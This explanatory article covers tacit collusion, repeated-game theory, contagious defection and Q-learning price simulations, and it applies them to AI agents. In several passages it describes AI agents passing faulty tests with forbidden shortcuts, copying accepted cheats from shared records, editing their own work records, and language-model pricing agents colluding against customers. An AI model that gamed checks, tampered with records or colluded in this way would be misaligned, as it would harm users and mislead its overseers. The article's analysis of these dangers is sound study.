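# Tacit collusion and the spread of cheating among AI agents in repeated games and markets

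## Repeated games, tacit collusion and cheating in plain terms

In economics, tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects its rivals to respond if it deviates. A common example is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. The owners have never spoken, but each can read the other's sign, and both charge more than they would if future profits did not matter. Firms now leave many pricing decisions to software, including AI agents that meet the same rivals repeatedly. AI agents also work in teams, submit code to automatic tests and make promises to one another. In these settings, one agent may break a rule for gain and others may start doing the same. The theory of repeated games applies to both problems.

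### One round

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a one-shot game the players choose once, at the same time, and never meet again. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

An equilibrium can be bad for the players, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the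 other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

Price competition can have the same structure. Suppose three sellers offer an identical good that costs 4 per unit to make. Each of 60 buyers wants one unit, will pay up to 10 for it and buys from the cheapest seller. Sellers who tie for the lowest price split the buyers equally. If all three charge 10, each serves 20 buyers at a margin of 6 and earns 120 per period. A seller who charges 9.99 instead gets all 60 buyers and earns 359.40, while the other two earn nothing. A rival can then charge 9.98, and so on. If prices can move in ever smaller steps, the undercutting stops only when the price reaches 4 and all three earn zero profit. At that point, a seller who charges more sells nothing, and one who charges less loses money on every unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition and its one-shot equilibrium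 the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium.

The link to the prisoners is easiest to see if the sellers have only two prices to choose from, say 10 and 7.

| Rivals who charge 10 | Own profit at 10 | Own profit at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 180 |
| One | 0 | 90 |
| Neither | 0 | 60 |

Charging 7 earns a seller more in every row, yet three sellers who all charge 7 earn 60 each instead of the 120 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, though a mild one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms. In a severe one, every additional cooperator raises both the total payoff and the payoff of everybody else. Among the three sellers, once one rival has cut its price to 7, a second seller who stays at 10 does nothing for a third who also stays at 10, and the joint profit is 180 whether or not the second seller holds out. One deviation is therefore enough to ruin the arrangement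 for those who keep to it. In a public-goods game, where the players pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally, one free rider only makes the pot smaller.

### Many rounds

In a repeated game, the same players play the one-shot game over and over and can react to what happened before. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains, in discussing pricing software, that a threat is empty in a single round because there is no later round in which to carry it out. With more rounds to come, a seller can charge 10 today and drop its price tomorrow if a rival undercuts it. Game theorists call this kind of plan a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until someone deviates, then punishes for a set time or forever. If the punishment makes deviating unprofitable, it enforces cooperation without a contract or a court.

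How well this works depends on how much future profits matter to the sellers. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 due next period counts as 90 today, and one due in two periods counts as 81. According to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate of R per period has δ = 1/(1 + R), so a rate of 5 per cent gives a δ of roughly 0.95. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. If the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, later profits carry the same weights as at δ = 0.9. The three sellers can hold the price at 10 if δ is high enough.

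This reasoning runs into a problem when the players know which round is last. If they know the game ends after round 100, that round is in effect a one-shot game, and no threat works in it. Round 99 then has no future worth protecting either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. People do not reliably follow this argument. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. Still, experimenters who want a clean test tend not to tell players when the game will end. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), an experiment in which language models set prices, the agents learn only that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds.

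### Collusion with and without an agreement

In explicit collusion, the kind most people associate with cartels, competitors communicate, agree on a price or on who gets which customers, and sometimes pay one another to uphold the agreement. Antitrust law usually bans it. Tacit collusion can produce the same prices without any communication. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that the word "collusion" may mislead lawyers in this case, because economists use it only to mean that the outcome resembles that of explicit collusion. They suggest that "tacit coordination" might be a better legal term. They also acknowledge that theory can identify the equilibria an industry might reach, including collusive ones, but does not predict which will emerge. Experiments and observation are therefore needed to find out whether AI agents actually arrive at the high price.

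High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, insist that collusion involves a scheme of reward and punishment that makes the high price worth keeping to. Without one, sellers may be charging too much because they have failed to find a more profitable price. The paper's example is an older simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which algorithms held back output and so raised prices. Some of these algorithms were short-sighted and had no memory of past moves, so they could not have punished anyone, yet they held back even more than the rest, which suggests bad learning. Buyers pay too much in either case, but a firm has good reason to replace a program that is missing out on profit and no reason to replace one that colludes profitably with its rivals.

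A forced-deviation test can help tell the two apart. The experimenter makes one agent deviate, for instance by cutting its price, and compares how its rivals respond with how they behave in a copy of the market where no agent deviated.

### The profit index

To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers need a common scale. Calvano and colleagues use

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

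where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit per firm in the one-shot competitive equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ the profit per firm when the firms jointly earn as much as they can. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the joint maximum, and it goes negative if the firms do worse than they would under ordinary competition. Suppose that firms in some market earn 20 each under competition, 60 each at the joint maximum and 50 each in the experiment. Then Δ = (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75: they have captured three quarters of what collusion could add.

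The same formula is still in use, for example in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines Δ using prices instead of profits. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, which has two firms with slightly different products, a shared price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices scores 0.5 on the price version and about 0.71 on the profit version. The profit score is higher because profit rises steeply at first and then hardly at all as the price nears the monopoly level. Firms that charge more than the monopoly price score above 1 on the price version, even though their profits are already falling. Figures from the two versions should not be compared without a conversion.

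### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then adjust it to favour responses that people find useful. A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, by using tools or making moves in a game, guided by a prompt and whatever history it is shown.

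*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies pricing agents that can communicate only through the prices they set. In every period, each firm's agent receives a prompt instructing it in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The prompt also includes the firm's unit cost, some text to deter absurdly high prices, and a market history of the last 100 periods. The history contains the prices of all firms but only the agent's own sales and profit. The agent is not given the demand formula or told that its competitor is a computer program.

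The prompt also contains the agent's own notes. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Fish and colleagues ask it to write down its plans and insights every period, and they paste these into the next prompt. Without the notes and the history, the agent would play every period as if it had never met its rival. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses much the same set-up, with four firms and a shorter history of 20 rounds. Its prompt template includes a made-up sample note about how rivals behave: "Prices have been stable for five rounds; small moves are not followed."

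The older pricing experiments used algorithms that learn by trial and error, chiefly Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each price has paid in each situation and updates one entry at a time. Such a program starts with no knowledge of the market and has to try bad prices to learn that they are bad. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, behaviour took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, while Fish and colleagues ran their language models for 300. The language model itself does not change during those periods, and anything the agent learns about its market is held in the prompt. A Q-learning program can learn to avoid price wars only by going through them. With a language model, the idea presumably appeared in its training text, although Fish and colleagues say that nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular documents.

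### Who gains when someone deviates

An agent deviates when it departs from what the other players or a rule would lead one to expect. Whether outsiders should welcome the deviation depends on what the agent is departing from.

In the example of the three sellers, the buyers spend 600 per period at a price of 10 and gain nothing, since the good is worth at most 10 to them. At a price of 4 they spend 240 and are better off by 360, the same amount that the sellers had been dividing among themselves. If the first seller to undercut lowers the price by one cent, the 60 buyers save only 60 cents in total. Nearly all of their gain comes later, if the rivals respond and the price keeps falling. A cartel's customers therefore benefit most when deviation spreads and lasts. If a short price war ends with a return to 10, they gain only while it lasts.

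Suppose an agent has to write a program that an automatic test will check. The test is faulty, and the agent passes it with a forbidden shortcut that doesn't do the job. The agent gets credit for a program that doesn't work, and the person who relied on the test is left with it. If other agents take up the shortcut, more people end up with broken programs. An agent that promises to contribute to a common project and then keeps its share similarly harms those who believed the promise.

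Economists, including Ivaldi and colleagues, often use "cheating" for undercutting a collusive price as well as for breaking a stated rule or promise for gain, though the two acts have opposite effects on outsiders. It is clearer to call the first "undercutting" and keep "cheating" for the second. The two overlap in an explicit cartel, where a member who undercuts breaks a promise to the other members but benefits the public.

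The word "cooperation" also needs care, because cooperation is not always desirable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is cooperation in a setting where it is undesirable, such as a market. In the prisoners' story, the two robbers help each other by staying silent, but the town is worse off because both return after only token sentences.

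Spread means that one agent's deviation makes it more likely that others deviate. It can happen by three routes:

- By retaliation, rivals answer a deviation with deviations of their own, as when one price cut sets off a price war.
- By imitation, an agent that sees another break a rule becomes readier to break it too, which *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested by giving AI agents a deviant, an honest or a silent teammate.
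- By copying a method, an agent takes over a trick that it might not have found alone, for instance from an accepted cheat, meaning a rule-breaking submission that an automatic check has passed and that other agents can see marked as accepted, as in the shared records of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026).

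## Theory of coordination without talk and of spreading defection

### When a shared high price holds

Take again the three sellers whose good costs 4 to make and whose 60 buyers will pay up to 10. Let them set prices period after period with no known end, and suppose each follows the harshest trigger strategy: charge 10 as long as everyone has charged 10, and charge 4 for ever after anyone charges less. Economists call this the grim trigger. A seller who stays at 10 earns 120 in every period. Each period's profit counts δ times as much as the one before it, so the whole stream is worth

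$$120 + 120\delta + 120\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{120}{1-\delta}$$

A seller who undercuts by a cent earns almost the entire 360 once and nothing afterwards. Staying at 10 is at least as good if 120/(1 − δ) ≥ 360, which means δ ≥ 2/3. The threat to charge 4 is credible because a seller whose competitors all charge 4 cannot do better than charge 4 as well.

For n equal sellers with a joint profit of Π per period, the same comparison gives

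$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \Pi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. With more sellers, each earns a smaller share of the profit by colluding and can take more of the market by undercutting. The joint profit Π cancels out, so sellers patient enough to hold the price at 10 could also hold it at 8 or 5.

In other games, the condition is δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), where D is the profit from deviating once, C is the profit from keeping to the arrangement and P is the profit during punishment. When the three sellers could choose only between 10 and 7, D was 180, C was 120 and P was 60, which gives a threshold of 1/2. The punishment is milder in that version, but the gain from deviating shrinks by more.

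Collusion is harder to sustain when rivals are slow to notice an undercut. If they take two periods, the undercutter collects 360 twice, worth 360(1 + δ), and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n. For three sellers, the threshold for δ rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. If they take k periods, the condition is δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Noticed after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
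| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The punishment need not last forever, but it can't be very short. With three sellers, the threat of a two-period price war doesn't deter undercutting. The undercutter earns 360 immediately, which is more than the discounted total it would earn by holding the price in that period and the two that follow. A three-period war is long enough if δ is at least about 0.81.

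These thresholds are easy to meet at ordinary interest rates. With δ = 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period, n sellers can collude if R ≤ 1/(n − 1). Three sellers can therefore collude at any rate up to 50 per cent per period, and ten at any rate up to 11 per cent. If firms change prices daily and the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, more than 7,000 sellers would meet the condition. Nobody expects that many sellers to hold a monopoly price, so impatience can't be the main obstacle. The model leaves out at least two others. Sellers have to settle on a price, and they have to notice when one of them departs from it.

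### The folk theorem and the choice of outcome

Game theorists knew the folk theorem before anyone published a proof, hence the name. Take any set of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each of them more than it could secure if all the others did their worst to it. If the players are patient enough and know enough about one another's past moves, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs. (For three or more players, the standard proofs add a technical condition that lets the group punish one player without punishing everybody equally.)

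A seller in the three-seller market can guarantee itself only zero, because its rivals can always charge 4. Together, the three can earn up to 360. Patient sellers can therefore sustain equilibria in which they earn 120 each, 5 each, or 300, 30 and 30 by taking turns at being the cheapest. Charging 4 in every period is also an equilibrium, at any δ. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach or explain how they would reach one without a shared plan at the start, so it is consistent with experiments in which agents settle at either 10 or 4.

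*A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models sellers who cannot talk to each other to agree on prices. They all know that rivals will at least match a price increase, but not who should go first or how high the price should climb. In the model, prices rise but settle below the best price the sellers could have sustained, so the sellers gain only part of the profit they could have earned by agreement. This result depends on the shared belief about matching, which already requires considerable mutual understanding between firms that have never spoken.

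### Secret price cuts

The grim trigger assumes that everyone sees every price. This is nearly true of petrol stations, but a steel mill can secretly give one customer a discount. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated collusion as a problem of information, asking how firms that had already agreed on prices would detect violations. He argued that once rivals detect a price cut, they match it and it is no longer profitable. If they detect cuts slowly or rarely, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that firms gain little by undercutting.

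In Stigler's model, if p is the chance that some rival hears about a discount given to any one customer, the chance that a rival hears of at least one of m such discounts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is only 1 per cent, this is 63.4 per cent for 100 customers and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. A seller can therefore hide a discount to one big chain much more easily than discounts to a thousand corner shops, and Stigler predicted that cartels would hold their prices for small buyers but cut them for large ones.

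Even if a secret price cut does not leak, rivals can infer it from the customers they lose, and a cut that attracts no business does them no harm. Stigler therefore defined perfect collusion as a state in which no buyer changes sellers voluntarily. His theory predicts that collusion should be weak where the important buyers are always new, as in construction, because sellers have no regular customers whose departure would reveal cheating. Collusion should be strong against governments that open sealed bids in public and read out every bidder's price. This procedure protects taxpayers against bribery, but it also helps firms overcharge them by giving the cartel perfect monitoring.

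Customers also switch sellers for reasons other than price, so the evidence of cheating is statistical. Stigler assumed that a seller becomes suspicious when it loses unusually many regular customers and one particular rival gains unusually many of them, which he estimated would happen by chance about 10 per cent of the time. He calculated how much business a seller could take from a rival without arousing suspicion. With three sellers, 20 buyers and a 95 per cent chance that a buyer stays with its supplier, the limit is 11.3 per cent of average sales. With 400 buyers it is only 2.1 per cent, because random switching averages out over many customers. With 20 buyers and an 80 per cent chance of staying, it is 19.3 per cent.

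A seller can take nearly the same amount from each rival unnoticed however many sellers there are, so its total gain grows with the number of rivals. With 100 buyers and 95 per cent loyalty, a seller with two rivals can gain about 9 per cent in total without being noticed, and one with nine rivals can gain about 38 per cent. This is a better explanation than impatience for why large cartels fail.

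*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) considers how long a seller should wait before reacting to lost sales. In its example, a seller expects ten customers a week but, by luck alone, gets fewer than ten in half of all weeks and fewer than eight in about half of those. Retaliating after one bad week may start a costly price war for no reason, but collecting several months of data first gives an undercutter several months of extra profit, which raises the thresholds in the table above.

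### Price wars without a deviation

Stigler described the problem in words and tables but did not work out what sellers would do in equilibrium. Green and Porter (1984) did so in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* and concluded that a cartel can go through repeated price wars even though no member ever deviates.

In their model, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and a random shock to demand. Each firm sees the price but neither the shock nor its rivals' output, so a low price may mean weak demand or high output by a rival. The firms restrict their output until the price falls below a fixed level, the trigger price. They then produce their one-shot equilibrium output (the Cournot equilibrium, for firms that choose quantities) for T − 1 periods, whatever happens to the price, before returning to restricted output.

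Write π^C for a firm's expected profit in a normal period, π^N for its profit during a price war and q for the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everybody keeps to the plan. The value of membership is then

$$V = \frac{\pi^N}{1-\delta} + \frac{\pi^C-\pi^N}{1-\delta+(\delta-\delta^T)\,q}$$

The first term is what the firm would earn from competing forever. The second is the extra profit from collusion, which shrinks as wars become more frequent (larger q) or longer (larger T). A firm that produces a little more than its share raises its profit today but also raises q. Collusion holds if the marginal gain exactly offsets the marginal increase in the risk of a war.

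Since every firm can do this calculation, every firm knows that its rivals have kept to the plan and that a drop in price means demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they skipped it on the grounds that nobody had cheated, low prices would no longer have consequences and overproducing would become profitable from the next period on. No single firm gains by staying out of the war, because the others are producing at the competitive level and its best reply is to do the same.

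Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which q is 0.025 and T is 11. A price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the industry is in a price war a fifth of the time. They chose these numbers to be close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. In normal weeks the firms may also restrict output slightly less than a monopolist would, because the cartel then needs fewer and shorter price wars.

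In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars help hold a cartel together. Regulators had sometimes taken them as a sign that the cartel kept falling apart, and concluded that they had no need to intervene. Customers get low prices for ten weeks, but the wars sustain the high prices they pay during the other forty. Forced-deviation tests are also harder to interpret in a noisy market, because a forced increase in one firm's output makes a war more likely but not certain. An experimenter who runs the test once may therefore see no response from rivals who are enforcing the arrangement.

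It is less clear how far the model applies to tacit collusion. Green and Porter grant that such a scheme could arise tacitly, but they find it natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the firms have to coordinate on a trigger price and a length of punishment. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment designed to include the model's assumptions. It supports the model's emphasis on monitoring, which was a key factor in collusion. But the behaviour best fitted permanent price wars, as under the grim trigger, rather than the temporary ones for which the theory is known.

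### Defection that spreads among strangers

In all of these models, the same firms face each other in every period. But many dealings are between strangers, where a player can't punish whoever wronged it because it may never meet them again or may not recognise them. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that cooperation can survive even then, sustained by the threat that defection will spread through the whole community and come back to whoever began it.

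*Community Enforcement Models with Complete Information* (Pei, 2023), a set of lecture notes, describes the model. In every round, an even number of players pair off at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator loses l. Players see only what happened in their own matches and never learn whom they met. Each player follows the contagion strategy, which is to cooperate until either player defects in one of their matches, and then defect in every later round.

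Suppose two of eight players are defecting. With probability 1/7 they meet each other, and the number of defectors stays at two. Otherwise each meets a cooperator, both cooperators start defecting, and the number rises to four. The expected number in the next round is 2 × 1/7 + 4 × 6/7 = 26/7, or about 3.7. In general, each cooperator among N players meets one of the d defectors with probability d/(N − 1), so the expected number of defectors in the next round is d + d(N − d)/(N − 1).

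| Defectors now (of 8) | Expected defectors next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 7.7 |

The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, then grows more slowly as defectors increasingly meet one another. Starting from a single defector, all eight players are defecting after about four rounds on average. When cheating spreads by copying, any number of readers may copy one bad submission, so the growth factor must be measured.

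A player considering defection must weigh an immediate gain of g against the later collapse of cooperation. If g is 0.5, two players who always play each other can sustain cooperation with the grim trigger when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Among eight anonymous players, a defector can keep exploiting cooperators for a few rounds before cooperation collapses, and working through the possible pairings gives a threshold of about 0.65. Anonymous players can therefore still sustain cooperation, but they must be more patient.

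Spreading defection benefits the public if the players are contractors who are randomly paired on tenders and have been refraining from bidding against each other. But if they are traders who have been delivering what they promised, it harms even people who never met the first defector.

### Why pass it on?

Getting players to start cooperating is easier than getting a player who has just met a defector to defect in the next round, as the strategy prescribes. Suppose a player meets a defector in the first round. The victim knows that the two of them are the only players involved in a defection so far. If the victim defects, it gains g from its next partner but makes that partner a third player who will spread defection. If it keeps cooperating despite its loss, it slows the collapse and has more rounds left with cooperative partners. When players care a great deal about the future, continuing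 to cooperate can be more attractive. If victims don't pass defection on, the threat that was meant to deter players from defecting in the first place isn't credible.

In the eight-player example with g and l both at 0.5, the victim prefers to defect only when δ is below about 0.98. Above that, the victim would rather accept the loss and keep cooperating, so players can be too patient for the contagion strategy to work. Kandori's own solution was to assume a large l, which makes it too risky to cooperate while there are defectors in the community. Pei notes that l has to become implausibly large as the community grows.

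Glenn Ellison found a better one in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, which with some probability triggers an amnesty that returns all players to cooperation. If an amnesty is likely to come soon, a victim gains little by cooperating to slow the spread of defection, and may as well defect. But the amnesty must not be so likely that defecting in the first place becomes attractive. Ellison proved that for patient players a suitable probability always exists, whatever g and l are. With eight players, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, an amnesty in roughly one round out of three is suitable.

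The proof uses the fact that an additional defector makes less difference when more players are already defecting. A player who is indifferent about being the first to defect will therefore prefer to defect once others have begun.

He also showed how to do without the lottery. The players treat the repeated game as several separate, interleaved games. With ten games, rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on belong to the first, and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on belong to the second. A defection in one game does not affect play in the others. Within each game the next round is ten periods away, so a δ of 0.99 works like 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. That is between 0.65 and 0.98, the range where players are patient enough to cooperate but impatient enough to punish.

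In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) later extended the positive result far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. They proved a folk theorem for anonymous strangers who have no records, no lottery and no way to talk.

A trading example shows why the extension was difficult. A seller chooses high or low effort, and a buyer chooses whether to trust. After one seller cheats her, the buyer meets a different seller. If cheating is still rare, the new seller is probably honest, and refusing to trust would only lose her a good trade. She therefore keeps trusting, and the seller who cheated her goes unpunished. A victim who defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains g, but the buyer gains nothing by punishing.

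*Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) solves this by having cheated buyers delay their response. In the equilibrium as Pei presents it, all sellers give good service for a long opening phase, bad service for a shorter second phase, and good service forever after. A cheated buyer keeps trusting sellers until the second phase. She loses nothing by refusing then, and she expects that many other buyers also know of cheats by that point. The result holds for large communities of patient players, but people and machines seem unlikely to arrive at such a timetable without being told.

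### Mistakes and players who always defect

Under contagion, a single slip among the eight players ends cooperation for good. Kandori acknowledged this weakness. In a passage quoted in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), he observed that "innocent players will necessarily be punished" and that a little noise brings cooperation down throughout the community. He thought this might be why such norms are rare.

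Ellison's amnesty partly solves this problem. If each player independently defects by mistake with a small probability in each round, the community repeatedly falls into defection and recovers, and patient players cooperate most of the time. In the version without a lottery, cooperation eventually breaks down for good, but patient players who seldom defect by mistake still lose little because the breakdown comes late.

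An amnesty doesn't help against a player who always defects. Ellison acknowledged that contagion would not support cooperation if there were one such "crazy" player. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that no other strategy could do better in a large anonymous group, provided that the number of such players is sufficiently uncertain.

Uncertainty about the number of bad players does more damage than the number itself. Cooperation among anonymous players works like a public good, since nobody can direct it at those who deserve it. A rational player can always imitate a bad one by defecting in every round, and would be deterred only if one more defector noticeably reduced everybody's cooperation. But if the group can't tell 90 bad players from 110, its behaviour can hardly depend on whether there are 100 or 101. Sugaya and Wolitzky use this to derive an upper bound on average payoffs that holds however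 patient the players are. In one example, a very large group has about 100 bad players on average, each player is bad or not independently of the rest, and g and l are both 0.5. Rational players can then get at most about 0.12, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

A group can protect cooperation by splitting into smaller groups or by letting players identify and talk to each other. If each player is bad with probability ε, the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, or about a hundred when one player in a hundred is bad. If players know each other's names but cannot send messages, each learns about only one other player per round, and cooperation fails if (1 − δ)√N is large. If partners can also exchange blacklists before they play, cooperation is possible whenever (1 − δ) log N is small. For 10,000 players, √N is 100 and log N is about 9, which roughly indicates how much faster information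 spreads when players pass it on.

### Thresholds and cascades

Kandori's players start defecting after meeting a single defector because it is in their interest. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter instead gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined in before that person does, and asked what a crowd would do.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and those two are enough for the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only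 from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The example is deliberately fragile, and under most distributions of thresholds a single change would have a smaller effect. But it shows why a group's behavior can be a poor guide to its members' dispositions. If a group of agents has access to a forbidden shortcut and never uses it, the agents may all be averse to cheating, or they may be one agent short of a cascade. Testing each agent alone would identify only those with a threshold of 0. To distinguish the two cases, one would have to vary how many others an agent sees cheating.

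In Granovetter's model, rioters imitate one another and do not act to punish whoever started the riot. Contagion in Kandori's sense is closer to retaliation, though it falls on bystanders. The difference matters for anyone who wants to stop the spread. Under Kandori's norm, a player cooperates because it expects to suffer from the collapse its defection would set off, whereas nothing similar deters Granovetter's first rioter.

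### Declining contributions in human groups

People in laboratory experiments behave somewhat as if they had thresholds, but their behavior changes more gradually. The usual test is the public-goods game. In Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter's version, from *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (2010), four people each get 20 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each point while the group gains 0.6. In many such experiments, people begin by giving a sizeable amount and give less and less over the rounds.

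To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter first asked their 140 participants to fill in a table showing how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 20. Real money depended on the answers. A little over half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. A little under a quarter gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. The same people also played ten rounds with changing partners, and in each round they stated what they expected the others to give. The experimenters could then check whether the tables and stated beliefs accounted for what people gave.

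To a large extent they did. Giving declined partly because free riders disappointed everyone else, but also because conditional cooperators typically gave somewhat less than they expected others to give. If everybody gives four fifths of the previous round's average, an opening contribution of 10 points falls to 8, then 6.4, and reaches about 1.3 by the tenth round, even with no free riders in the group. In simulations with the participants' own tables, groups also drifted towards free riding even though most of their members weren't selfish.

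Because partners changed, no one could hope to discipline a particular person by giving less. The decline came from what people believed about others and how they responded to those beliefs. Giving less was not cheating in the strict sense, because the participants had made no promise and broken no rule, but those who gave early on still lost out.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

These results hold for players with particular abilities, only some of which AI agents have. The simplest of these abilities is memory. The grim trigger and the contagion strategy each require a player to remember only whether anyone has defected. Pricing agents that see a fixed number of past rounds, like those Fish and colleagues studied, do not necessarily forgive a deviation once it is no longer in their record. Each round of punishment adds another low price to the record, so the price war can sustain itself.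 Erasing an agent's memory does make it forgive, but Ellison's amnesty works because all players return to cooperation together. If a single agent starts afresh among defectors and follows the contagion strategy, it will soon meet one of them and defect again.

Agents on a platform may have stable account names, which would make blacklists possible, or they may be able to open a new account after every broken promise. Many agents may also be copies of one model. If a flaw makes either all of the copies defect or none of them, a rational player knows that it is not in a flawed population, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound does not bind. A population that mixes models, prompts and owners comes closer to their assumption that the number of bad players is uncertain.

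Patience is hard to define for a language model. In a Q-learning program, the programmer sets the discount factor δ. A language-model agent has only an instruction such as "maximise long-run profit", so researchers have to infer from its behaviour how much weight it gives to later rounds. The trigger condition must hold for each seller separately, so one short-sighted agent could be enough to break an equal split. Researchers have tried unequal patience among language-model sellers.

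Software probably differs most from the classic models in what it can observe. A program can read a rival's posted price within minutes, which removes the delay that raises the thresholds and much of the doubt Stigler's sellers faced. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) find in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that cooperation in larger groups depends on the discount rate relative to how much information the monitoring can carry per player. Cooperation is impossible when that ratio is large, but a folk theorem holds when it is small and the group monitors its members at random. Kandori's players learn one thing per round, while an agent with access to a shared log can read what every other agent did. Among sellers, this makes a high price easier to police, at the customers' expense. In a team, it can help expose a broken rule, but agents that read the log may also learn from it how to break the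 rule, in which case Granovetter's model of crowds fits better than Kandori's model of strangers.

A log also has to be accurate. Kandori's second result is a folk theorem for communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that others update systematically. The theorem assumes that members can't tamper with their labels. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies the case where players can alter their own records, as an agent can if it has write access to the files that describe its work.

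## Simulated markets with learning algorithms

The folk theorem allows many outcomes, and the easiest way to find out which ones sellers reach is to let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The experimenter knows demand and costs exactly and can read each program's whole strategy at any moment. Most of these experiments use Q-learning.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each state, meaning everything it remembers about the past, and one column for each price it could charge. The number in a cell, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted profit from charging a in state s and choosing the best-looking price ever after. Each period, the program finds the row for the current state s, charges a price a, records its profit π and the new state s′, and corrects the one cell it used:

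$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The term in brackets is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best cell in the next row. The learning rate α sets how far the old number moves towards this sum.

Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, and both sellers charged 1.78 last period. The cell for charging 1.78 again is 6.46 and the cell for 1.62 is 6.48, so the program undercuts. It earns 0.355, instead of the 0.323 it would have earned at 1.78. But the best cell in the row for the new state is only 6.20, because rivals in that state have tended to charge less. The new estimate of the value of undercutting is therefore 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.245, and the cell for 1.62 falls to 0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × 6.245, or about 6.44. This is below 6.46, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will stay there, even though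 it was given no instructions about price wars.

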